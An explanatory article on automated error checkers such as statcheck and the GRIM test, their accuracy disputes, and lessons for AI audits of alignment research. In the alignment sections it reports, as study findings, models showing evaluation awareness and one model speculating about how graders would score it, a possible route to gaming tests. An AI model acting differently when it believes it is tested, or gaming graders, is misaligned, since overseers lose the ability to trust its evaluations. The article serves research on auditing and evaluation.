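# What automated error checkers in science teach about using AI to audit alignment research

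## Automated checks on research papers and the case of alignment research

Automated error checking is the use of software to look for faults in research papers, often long after publication and in numbers too large for any team of human readers. The early programs were narrow. The best documented, statcheck, dates from 2015 and only recomputes the p-values printed in psychology papers and lists those that do not match. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. A program like statcheck, which applies a fixed rule to a paper, is a checker. Language models have since made a broader tool possible, the AI reviewer, which is a model, alone or in a pipeline with other software, that reads a whole paper and lists its faults. Either tool can be used in an audit, which is an examination of finished research, by people or machines, to see whether its claims hold.

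Both tools produce flags. A flag is a single report that something in a paper looks wrong, and it may be mistaken. Michèle Nuijten, a psychologist who helped develop statcheck, explained in the guest post *Making error detection easier* that the team never expected the program to be as accurate as a manual search. They wanted to estimate how common errors are across a large sample, and to give researchers a way to "flag possible problems" in their own work.

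Checking papers for errors matters because researchers build on one another's work. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a language model to count errors in published AI papers, makes the usual argument that an unnoticed mistake can spread into follow-up studies, distort comparisons between methods and end up in deployed products.

### Mistakes, misconduct and weak inference

People who talk about "checking papers" may mean any of three jobs, and each calls for different evidence.

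Finding mistakes is the simplest kind of automated check. The Black Spatula Project is an open initiative that tests how well language models find errors in papers. It is named after a study whose simple arithmetic error led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. Anyone could see the problem by redoing the calculation, without suspecting the researchers of misconduct.

Detecting misconduct requires examining how a paper was produced. *Problematic Paper Screener*, by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, described a tool that searches 130 million publications every week for "tortured phrases", such as "bosom peril" in place of "breast cancer". These phrases typically appear when someone uses paraphrasing software to hide copied text from plagiarism detectors. The odd wording does little harm in itself, but it is evidence of copying, so flagging it implies an accusation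 in a way that flagging an arithmetic error does not.

Judging whether a conclusion follows is harder, because every number in a paper can be right, and everyone involved honest, while the evidence is still too weak for the claim. One example is the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their makers. Anthropic makes the Claude models and had published a report on the dangers they might pose. METR's reviewers, who saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Recalculating the numbers can't settle that kind of disagreement, because it is about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

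Confusing these jobs does harm in two ways. A report of possible errors can be read as an accusation of misconduct. In 2016 a researcher posted statcheck's reports on about 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer, a public comment site that many scientists associated with exposing misconduct, and some of the anger that followed came from that association. Readers can also treat a paper's passing an arithmetic check as support for its conclusion, a mistake that draws less attention.

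### From a flag to a correction

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes unusually clearly what happens after an AI flags an error. A mathematician in Guadalajara, he had used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest, including one of his own from 2023. He had wondered for some time about a subtle calculation in that paper's last section. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol detected an error in the proof of Theorem 17, where he and his co-authors had misdescribed the kernels of certain transformations (roughly, which points a transformation sends to the same place).

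The next step is adjudication, in which someone decides whether the flag is right. Castillo-Ramirez did this himself for this paper and the four others in which the AI had flagged a mistake, and he found that all five mistakes were real. He was very well placed to judge, since he knew the subject and, in one case, had written the theorem. This result doesn't show whether the AI missed mistakes in the papers it didn't flag.

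Then someone has to notify the authors, the journal or the public. Here the author had run the check, so notification took no extra work. In other cases it can come too early. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* describes YesNoError, a project that listed papers on its website after a language model had flagged possible errors in them, although people still had to check most of the findings. Readers of such a list learn that a paper is under suspicion before anyone knows whether it is wrong.

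Correction is the last step, and many correctly flagged errors never reach it. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public. Nobody amends the published version, and specialists pass the correction on among themselves as "folklore", so a newcomer who reads only the paper will not find it.

### Counting right and wrong flags

How well a tool works depends on four counts. In an invented example, a checker examines 1,000 reported results, 100 of which are wrong.

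| | Result is wrong | Result is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 flags on correct results are false positives, and the 20 errors the checker missed are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of correct results that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. The base rate is the share of checked items that have real errors, here 10 percent.

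An author who receives a flag cares about precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the checker. In this example, more than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the checker flags only 5 percent of correct results.

To fill in such a table for a real tool, someone has to know where the errors are. One way is to insert a known mistake into a paper and see whether the reviewer finds it. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, did this with 200 articles from leading journals and four language models as reviewers. The models each caught between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the inserted flaws, which directly measures their sensitivity to flaws of that sort.

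Specificity is harder to measure. When the same models reviewed the articles, 605 of 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun reads this as low specificity because the articles had already passed editorial review. That is probably a fair description of how harsh the models were, but the 605 reviews can't be counted as false positives. Published papers do contain errors, and a recommendation to revise applies to the whole paper rather than to a single flagged item.

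Base rates also depend on what counts as an error. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger sorts 793 mathematics preprints by what an AI search for counterexamples found. Among the 656 from before August 2026, the search found problems in 64 percent. Most of these were gaps in the literal wording or errors that were simple to repair; only 39 papers, about 6 percent, had a central claim that needed reworking. The rate also changed over time, with a major problem in two of the 137 papers from August and September.

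### What alignment researchers claim

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as intended and how to tell whether they do. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed outlet for the field, invites work on "understanding, predicting and steering AI systems". *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which consists of experiments, from two other kinds of work: conceptual research on what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Auditors have the most to check in empirical research, because it produces numbers they can recompute and usually artefacts they can inspect, such as the code, data, logs and model outputs behind a paper.

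Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they measure an alignment proxy, such as a score on an honesty test, and use it to draw conclusions about alignment. Most of the field's papers rely on this kind of inference, and three typical claims show how much it can vary.

Take a benchmark result first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, among them deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). They score a method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

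closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If an untrained model scores 0.4 on an honesty test with a maximum of 1, and training lifts it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. A checker could recompute every one of these fractions, but cannot determine by arithmetic which of the work's titles fits the results better. Another version is called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops "reliably" and narrows the kind of failure.

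Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, make a different kind of claim. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools go through transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, the level at which the internal evidence connects that awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the other safety tests. cheema does not dispute the 43 percent figure, and the criticism, which is of weak inference, would hold even if every score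 were correct.

Safety assessments of models go furthest beyond their data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised as numbered claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training the models received and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents. These are judgements of probability, and it is hard to say what would count as a false positive when checking them.

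### AI as author and auditor

By 2026 AI reviewing is ordinary in some parts of science. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one labelled AI review, according to a survey of such tools by the team behind the Alignment Journal. Opinion on the quality of AI reviews is split. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found them better than expert human reviews by every measure they could construct. Hamroun's much gloomier figures were published within a week of that paper. The two studies measured different things, and a review can be more useful than a human's but still miss most planted flaws.

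Research agents now write papers too, and their developers are building auditors to check them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) put 36 errors into an agent-generated machine-learning paper and tested whether human experts would find more of them in an hour with help from audit agents. In Chen and colleagues' alignment study, agents proposed methods and ran the experiments, while separate AI monitors compared each write-up with its code.

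The closest thing so far to an AI audit of a safety assessment is a review that Anthropic commissioned from one of its own models. Before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussion channels. It asked the model to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns, and to ignore typos. Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and reported no false statements, but it objected to one inference. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.8's growing tendency to speculate about how graders would score it had not affected its outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for that kind of gaming, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

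That is a useful flag, and of the difficult kind. It is less clear how reassuring the rest of the review is. The significance of "no false statements" depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, which the verdict does not show, and the company under review supplied the reviewer, the prompt and the evidence. Anthropic also discloses that when the model was not instructed to avoid earlier reviews, it found the one it had written for the previous system card and produced something very similar.

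### Which lessons carry over

We have about ten years of evidence on Statcheck and its successors, most of it from psychology and other fields with large literatures. Some of the findings might not hold for alignment research, for at least three reasons.

Nuijten thought statcheck could in theory extend to other subjects, but said a very specific reporting standard was "absolutely essential", because a program has to be told what to search for. Alignment research, a small and young field, has no comparable standard. The Alignment Journal's planners see few settled methodological conventions in it, and expect integrity checks designed for clinical trials or standard machine-learning benchmarks to transfer poorly. But they point out that a small field's low volume of submissions lets them audit by hand and try tools that a large journal would not risk.

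Much of the evidence is also private. A psychologist can recompute a p-value from the numbers printed in a paper, but outsiders often cannot examine the model or the logs behind an alignment claim. Even an auditor with privileged access may be unable to publish the evidence it relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the support for the report's conclusion on trust.

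The results of alignment research may also guide decisions to deploy AI. Anthropic writes in its system card that findings from outside testers inform its launch decisions. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that undetected errors in automated research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI has tried to deceive them. The psychologists who objected in 2016 worried mostly about false flags and their effect on reputations. In a safety assessment, a missed error seems worse than a false flag. That is a reason to tolerate more false flags, as long as the few people able to judge them have time to do so.

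## How statcheck tests a reported result, and how accurate it is

Before statcheck, psychologists had been recalculating published p-values by hand. They found many that were wrong, but Nuijten recalls that combing through the papers took a huge amount of time. Sacha Epskamp, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, read one of these studies, from 2011, and set out to automate the job in R, a programming language for statistics.

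The job suits a computer because psychologists report their tests with some redundancy. A full report contains a test statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data; the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size; and the p-value. Anyone can compute the p-value from the first two numbers. If the printed p-value doesn't match the result, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong or not mean what it appears to, but statcheck cannot tell which.

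### From a file to a flag

Statcheck first converts an article, usually a PDF or a web page, into plain text. Some results are lost in the conversion because certain journals typeset symbols such as "=" and "<" as images. The statcheck manual therefore recommends using the web version of an article when available.

Statcheck then searches for results written in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as t(28) = 2.20, p = .03. It covers t, F, χ², Z and Q tests and correlations. Researchers often put an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value, but the search is strict, and the developers give "F(2,70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02" as an example of a result that it overlooks. It usually misses results in tables too.

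For each result it finds, statcheck recomputes the p-value. By default it assumes a two-tailed test, which counts effects in either direction as evidence. It then compares the new p-value with the printed one, allowing for rounding. A printed t of 2.20 could stand for any value from 2.195 to 2.205, so statcheck calculates the range of p-values that would fit.

A mismatch between the printed and recomputed p-values is called an inconsistency. If the two values also fall on different sides of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, it is a decision inconsistency (a "gross inconsistency" in older papers). Three invented results show how the labels work.

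| Reported result | Recomputed p | Label |
|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .03 | .036 | Inconsistency |
| t(28) = 1.95, p < .05 | .061 | Decision inconsistency |
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .11 | .036 | Decision inconsistency |

In the first row, the p-values that fit a t of 2.20 run from .0358 to .0366, all of which round to .04. Perhaps the researcher cut off the last digit instead of rounding. The result is significant either way.

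The second row is more serious, unless the researcher ran a one-tailed test. Such a test counts only effects in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value to .031 and makes the printed claim correct. Statcheck has an option that searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" and, if it finds any of them, accepts every result that would be correct as a one-tailed test. The search is crude because a single mention, even about a different analysis, applies this rule to the whole article. The option is off by default, according to the reference manual for the current version, *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values* (Nuijten, 2026).

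The third row shows the first test again, but here the researcher ran three tests and corrected for that. The more tests someone runs, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. To apply the Bonferroni correction, the researcher can either divide the threshold by three and compare .036 with .0167, or multiply the p-value by three and compare .109 with .05. The two methods are equivalent, and the result is not significant either way. But if the researcher multiplies and reports p = .11, statcheck gives the result the more serious of its two labels, even though the correction is valid.

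The statcheck manual acknowledges this problem and advises authors to report corrected results so that the numbers still match. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, goes further and calls the multiplied p-value an incorrect adjustment. That seems too harsh, because the two methods always lead to the same conclusion.

The rule also accepts results that a human reader would question. The manual's example is "a significant difference, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p-value is .054, which is above the significance threshold, but statcheck accepts the result because .054 rounds to .05.

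### Half of psychology papers

In 2016 Nuijten and colleagues reported running statcheck on articles from eight journals that publish many psychology papers, from as early as 1985 up to 2013. They downloaded 30,717 articles, and the program found at least one readable result in 16,695 of them, for a total of 258,105 results. It labelled 9.7 percent of these results as inconsistencies and 1.4 percent as decision inconsistencies.

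The better-known figures are per paper. Of the papers with readable results, 49.6 percent had at least one inconsistency, and 12.9 percent had at least one decision inconsistency. These rates are much higher than the rates per result because a typical paper had 11 results, and a single inconsistent one is enough for the paper to be counted.

The sample was large but uneven. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* supplied 101,621 of the results, nearly two fifths, while only 24 percent of the articles from the Public Library of Science had any result that statcheck could read. Nobody went through the quarter of a million results to confirm the flags, so the study measured how often statcheck flags psychology papers, not how often those papers contain errors.

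Many of the mismatches were also small. Schmidt (2017), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, summarises a reanalysis by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who attributed most of the mismatches to copying errors, very small p-values printed as .000, "<" used for "=", and tests that the program did not recognise properly. About a third of the printed p-values that didn't match were too high, which would not help a researcher exaggerate a finding.

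### One set of papers, two verdicts on accuracy

The developers compared statcheck's flags with a manual check in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They reported a sensitivity between 85.3 and 100 percent, a specificity between 96.0 and 100 percent, and an overall accuracy between 96.2 and 99.9 percent, depending on settings and assumptions. Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern who titled a reply "Statcheck does not work", calculated a sensitivity of 52 percent from the same data.

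The data came from an earlier project in which researchers checked 1,120 results by hand in 48 papers from two journals. Statcheck read 685 of the results, or 61.2 percent. The table compares how the researchers and statcheck counted inconsistencies of any kind.

| | Results counted | Right flags | False flags | Missed errors | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, one-tailed search off | 685 | 34 | 26 | 0 | 100% |
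| Developers, one-tailed search on | 685 | 29 | 19 | 5 | 85.3% |
| Developers, search on, strict criteria | 685 | 47 | 1 | 5 | 90.4% |
| Schmidt, search on | 1,120 | 29 | 19 | 27 (estimated) | 51.8% |

The first two rows show what the one-tailed search does. Turning it on removed seven false flags and lost five right ones.

The gap between 85 and 52 percent comes almost entirely from the 435 results that statcheck never read. The developers left them out. Schmidt counted any inconsistencies among them as missed. Nobody reported how many there were, so he had to estimate. His total of 27 is the five known misses plus 22 more, which is what one gets by assuming that unread results are wrong about as often as the others, roughly 5 percent of the time. On that assumption each figure follows from the other:

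share of results read × sensitivity on those results = 0.612 × 0.853 ≈ 0.52

So the two sides agree about how the program performed, and the developers disclosed that it left some results unread. In her plain-language account, LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), Nuijten listed the detection rate of roughly 60 percent as the first of two main findings. Still, people tend to quote only the accuracy figure, which is weak because a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 651 of the 685 results, or 95 percent.

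Anyone who publishes a sensitivity for an AI reviewer of alignment papers will also have to choose whether to measure it against all the errors in a paper or only those in the parts the tool managed to process. Someone reading a report that lists no errors needs the first figure.

#### Corrected p-values

The other disagreement is about what counts as a false flag. Schmidt took it up after statcheck reports on two of his papers appeared on PubPeer. In one paper, the program had read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18. Schmidt checked the flags and found four real mistakes. In the other, it had read 51 of 82 tests, and one of its 17 flags was right.

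Most of the false flags came from corrected p-values printed next to uncorrected degrees of freedom. Schmidt's experiments measured the same people under several conditions, and the usual F test for such data assumes sphericity, roughly that the differences between conditions all vary to the same extent. When this assumption fails, researchers apply the Huynh-Feldt or Greenhouse-Geisser correction, which multiplies the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one and usually makes the p-value larger. Many researchers still print the original degrees of freedom by custom, because fractional ones are confusing to read, so statcheck recomputes p from the wrong inputs. For example, Schmidt reported F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. Statcheck computed p = .038 and reported a possible change in statistical significance, although Schmidt's p-value was the appropriate one.

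Schmidt concluded from this that statcheck is likely to flag researchers who apply a necessary correction and will pass those who forget it. He also doubted the developers' claim that corrections were rare. In 2016 they had searched their articles for the names of two corrections and found "Bonferroni" in 96 and "Huynh-Feldt" in nine. Yet two papers with Huynh-Feldt corrections had turned up in the hand-checked sample of 49 (one was later dropped because of a retraction). Schmidt calculated that the odds of this were about one in 10,000 if the developers' count was right.

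He was right about the count, and the developers accepted in 2017 that corrections were more common than they had first estimated. To test whether corrections could explain the high rate of inconsistencies, they also looked at papers that mentioned one of five corrections. Of the 798 inconsistencies in those papers, 97 (12 percent) involved a correction. The share was zero for two of the five corrections and a third for Greenhouse-Geisser. Corrections therefore can't account for the finding that half of psychology papers have an inconsistency. They matter much more to a researcher who uses them in every paper, as Schmidt's 30 false flags out of 35 show.

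The strict criteria in the table treat these cases differently. Under them, 11 results with Huynh-Feldt corrections and seven with "p = .000" become real inconsistencies, because the printed numbers don't fit together or can't be literally true. That moves 18 flags from one column to the other. The share of flags that are right goes from 60 percent, the figure Schmidt quotes, to 98 percent. (The developers' table originally gave five false flags here instead of one. Pleunes noticed when recalculating the percentages, and the developers corrected it.)

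The strict count is defensible as a test of whether three printed numbers match, but not as a test of whether the p-value is wrong. An author who receives a report of "potentially incorrect statistical results" will naturally take it to mean that the p-value may be wrong. The APA's manual did not discuss how to report such corrections, so there was no official rule to settle the matter.

The hand-checked sample contains only results reported as significant, which makes the figures for decision inconsistencies look better than they should. This rule would have excluded both Schmidt's p = .053 and the invented p = .11 above. The test therefore left out corrections that push a p-value over the threshold, which produce the most serious false flags. The sample is also small, with 34 inconsistencies on the developers' ordinary count and eight decision inconsistencies. For a sensitivity of 29 out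 of 34, sampling error alone gives a range of about 70 to 95 percent.

#### What each figure is good for

The developers' figures apply best to an author who writes every result in APA style and runs statcheck before submitting. The program will read nearly all of the results, and the author knows which ones are corrected or one-tailed. Schmidt himself thought the program useful at this stage because it had found five real typos in his papers.

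Schmidt's figure is the one to use for a published paper with no flags. If the program misses about half the inconsistencies in published papers, a clean report is only weak evidence that a paper has none. Schmidt had noticed people on Twitter boasting of a "health certificate" after their studies passed.

Schmidt also calculated phi, the correlation between being flagged and being wrong, which is 0 if flags are unrelated to errors and 1 if they match perfectly. He got .54. Phi combines the effects of unread results and disputed flags in one number, so it is useful for comparing tools on the same papers but poor for diagnosing what is wrong with one tool. Without the unread results, the same formula gives about .70, and if the 18 disputed flags count as right, it gives about .94.

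Statcheck's developers first wanted to estimate how common errors are, and for that purpose some of its mistakes cancel out. In the hand-checked sample, it flagged 7.0 or 8.8 percent of the results it read, depending on the one-tailed setting. The true error rate was 5.0 percent on the ordinary count and 7.6 percent on the strict count, which treats "p = .000" and mismatched corrections as errors. By that standard, the 2016 estimates are somewhat too high on the ordinary count and about right on the strict one.

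### The 2024 critique and later versions

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, also criticizes statcheck mainly for the results it doesn't read. Böschen, a psychologist at the University of Hamburg who had written a rival extraction program called get.stats, tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results.

Statcheck failed to read results written with any of 21 common or plausible departures from APA style. Some departures are trivial, such as a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets, or a missing separator before the p. Others are good practice, such as printing an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen expects the problem to get worse as more researchers follow guidelines that ask for effect sizes and confidence intervals. The list is a little unfair in places, because it includes a p-value printed alone, which no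 program could check.

Böschen's best point is that statcheck, unlike a spellchecker, omits what it doesn't recognize instead of flagging it. A typo in a result's format can therefore hide an error in its numbers. The R version gives a rough warning by reporting the share of all detected p-values that belonged to a complete APA result, but the user has to know to look at it.

The other 156 made-up results that exposed problems, or were meant to, used each letter of the alphabet in turn as the name of a test. Statcheck took most of them for χ² tests. Few papers report a test called "A", but the same misreading affects R², a common measure of how well a model fits the data. Statcheck read Böschen's R2(12) = .3, p < .05 as a χ² test, recomputed the p-value as 1 and flagged a decision inconsistency. This is a real bug, but we can't estimate from a list of invented strings how often it occurs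 in published papers. Nor does the list support Böschen's claim that statcheck fails to check most results in the literature, at least for psychology, where the developers had measured a detection rate of about 60 percent.

Later releases have fixed some of these problems. According to the change log for statcheck (2026), version 1.6.1, released on 26 October 2026, has a new PDF converter, reads two-column pages in the right order and handles "=", "<" and the symbols in χ² better. The developers now also test the program's output against statistics extracted by hand. But statcheck still finds only results in APA style and has no setting for corrected p-values. By default, it counts "p = .000" as an error, in line with the strict criteria. The statcheck website still quotes the 2017 accuracy range, which the developers measured on version 1.2.2.

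Böschen's *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that turns table cells into text, decodes the asterisks that stand for significance levels, and compares the printed p-values with recomputed ones. Where a table gives only an effect and its standard error, the program divides the effect by the standard error and treats the ratio as a Z statistic. This is safe only in large samples. With 10 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 2.1 has a p-value of .036 if treated as a Z statistic but .062 by the proper t test, so in a small study the program could report a decision inconsistency where none exists.

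### Language models as readers

If statcheck calculates correctly but extracts tests poorly, the obvious remedy is to replace the extraction step. Pleunes did this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The script splits a paper into 500-word segments that overlap by a few words, and prompts the model to list every test with its numbers, whether it is one-tailed, and any sphericity correction. Ordinary code then recalculates the results. Pleunes ran each paper through the script three times and kept the most frequent answer, at a cost of about two cents per paper.

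The test used 40 of the 48 hand-checked papers, with 869 listed results. The script found 805 of them, or 92.6 percent. Of the 64 it missed, 51 should not have been listed, because 45 had no p-value, five were repeats and the human coders had converted one into a different test. Without those 51, the script found 98.4 percent. It also found five results that the coders had overlooked, and Pleunes checked the papers to confirm that the model had not made them up.

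That rate isn't directly comparable with statcheck's 61.2 percent, because Pleunes dropped eight papers whose tables were missing from the web versions. But even if the script had found nothing in those eight papers, it would have read 805 of 1,120 results, compared with 685 for statcheck. Removing the 51 improper entries from statcheck's total would raise statcheck's rate only to about 64 percent.

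On the results it read, the script raised 53 correct flags and 11 false ones, and missed one inconsistency. Seven of the false flags were for "p = .000". Three others arose because the model copied the wrong sign, for example ">" where the paper had "<", and the last came from treating a one-tailed test as two-tailed. Misreading a clearly printed sign is a new kind of fault, and a human who checks the flag can spot it in seconds. A misreading that made a wrong result look consistent would be much harder to notice.

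These counts also suggest that Schmidt's estimate of 52 percent was not too pessimistic. The results that statcheck could read in 48 papers contained 34 inconsistencies. The script checked a wider range of results in 40 of the same papers and found 54. Results outside APA style therefore seem to be wrong at least as often as the rest, although the two studies may have classified some borderline cases differently.

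The same approach did much worse on the GRIM test, which checks whether a printed average is possible. If 30 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average can be 6.00 (180 divided by 30) or 6.03 (181 divided by 30), but not 6.02. The arithmetic is easier than statcheck's, but the model has to find the average, find the size of the right group and establish that the answers were whole numbers, and these details may be paragraphs apart. Pleunes's script caught few of the errors it should have, and often failed to determine whether the test applied to a given average.

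## Why accurate checkers still flag sound papers

A checker can pass 98 percent of correct results and still be wrong about most of the results it flags. When errors are rare, the 2 percent of correct results that it flags can outnumber them.

### From specificity to precision

Suppose a checker examines 100,000 results, of which 1.4 percent are wrong, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It flags 1,260 of the 1,400 wrong results. It also flags 2 percent of the 98,600 correct ones, which is 1,972. Only 1,260 of its 3,232 flags are right, a precision of 39 percent. In general:

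precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

These inputs are illustrative. The 1.4 percent is the rate at which statcheck flagged decision inconsistencies in 2016, and the other two are round numbers.

In this example, improving specificity can raise precision much more than improving sensitivity can, which is easier to see with odds. Before the check, the odds that a result is wrong are 14 to 986. A flag multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the share of correct results that the checker flags, here 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. The new odds are 630 to 986, which again means a 39 percent chance that the result is wrong. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 42 percent, while raising specificity from 98 to 99.5 percent would raise it to 72 percent. The table keeps sensitivity at 90 percent and varies the other two inputs.

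| Share of results that are wrong | Precision at 98% specificity | Precision at 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 1.4% | 39% | 72% |
| 10% | 83% | 95% |

If a checker wrongly flags 2 percent of correct results, a sound paper with ten results has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98^10), and a sound paper with 50 results has a 64 percent chance. These figures assume that false flags occur independently, which is probably too simple. In Schmidt's two papers, 30 of 35 statcheck flags were false, and most had the same cause. If false flags cluster like that, fewer sound papers get any, but those that do get more of them.

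Statcheck does better in practice than this illustration. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, ran it on 394 papers from 2012 and checked every flag by hand. They found 337 real inconsistencies and 40 false flags, a precision of 89 percent. For decision inconsistencies, the most serious kind, they found 44 real ones and 14 false flags among about 4,700 results without such an error. Precision for these was only 76 percent, even though specificity was roughly 99.7 percent.

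The same arithmetic applies to audits of alignment papers. More serious errors are probably rarer, so a larger share of the flags for them will be false unless the auditor's specificity is also higher.

### Correct flags that mislead

Some flags are wrong because the program extracts a number incorrectly or applies its rule where the rule doesn't fit. Claesen and colleagues list corrections for multiple tests, one-tailed tests and commas used as decimal points as possible causes. Other flags are correct but trivial, such as those for rounding slips that change nothing. Even a correct and important flag can mislead readers who take it as a sign of misconduct.

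Most accuracy figures leave out the other two problems because only misreadings count as false positives. If a researcher cuts off the last digit of a p-value instead of rounding it, and statcheck flags the mismatch, the flag counts as a success in a validation study, though the researcher may well find it a nuisance.

Trivial flags can do damage when people treat all flags alike. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a blog post about a three-day hackathon, describes a trial run on a small meta-analysis, which pooled the results of eight studies on whether people behave less ethically when their self-control is depleted. The team removed the four studies in which statcheck or the GRIM test of averages had found an inconsistency. The pooled effect rose from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction. As the team knew, typos and rounding can cause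 such flags, so this rule can discard a whole study over one typo.

It is harder to test whether inconsistencies indicate misconduct, but two studies have checked whether they are more common when researchers don't share their data. In 2011 Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar compared psychologists who shared their data on request with those who did not. They found a decision inconsistency in seven of the 28 papers whose data was not shared and in none of the 21 others. When Claesen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 286 papers, the corresponding figures were 14 of 178 (8 percent) and seven of 108 (6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. The larger sample gives little reason to treat an inconsistency as a sign of secrecy, let alone fraud.

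### Impossible averages

Pleunes's script struggled to apply the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If 17 people answer in whole numbers, a total of 58 gives an average of 3.41 and a total of 59 gives 3.47, so a printed average of 3.45 is impossible. The general method is to take the range of values that would round to the printed average, multiply both ends by the number of people, and check for a whole number in between. In this example, the resulting range is 58.565 to 58.735, which contains no whole number.

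The test works best on small samples. With 17 people, only 17 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a random wrong average has an 83 percent chance of failing. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal average passes.

Brown and Heathers introduced the test in *The GRIM Test* (2016). They took 260 recent articles from leading journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one average that appeared impossible, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine data sets and found at least one reporting error in each. That is a good record, but nine cases are few, and authors who agree to share their data may not be typical.

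Since the arithmetic is certain, false flags come from mistaken assumptions about the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five things that a user has to get right:

- The answers were whole numbers. Ages often fail this condition because researchers may calculate them from dates of birth.
- The average comes directly from those answers and not from a composite score.
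- The sample size is the one behind that particular average, after any missing answers.
- The number of decimals is clear. With 16 people, 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, so a dropped zero can decide the outcome.
- The software rounded halves upwards, as the test assumes.

Composite scores caused the best-known dispute. Wisman and Shrira had reported that men could respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal, and a critic, Sakaluk, flagged several of their averages as impossible. He had assumed one rating per man for each odour. Wisman and Shrira replied that they had averaged two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of men. With that divisor, some of the flagged averages were possible.

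*GRIMMER*, a guide to scrutiny, an R package for such checks, uses a made-up example to show how easily a missing input can make a checker flag consistent averages. The example tests six averages from 40 people on a three-question scale. Three of them fail if the user forgets to enter the number of questions, and all six pass once the user enters it. The guide also warns that the GRIMMER test, a version of the check for standard deviations, has a bug that can make one of its steps flag consistent values.

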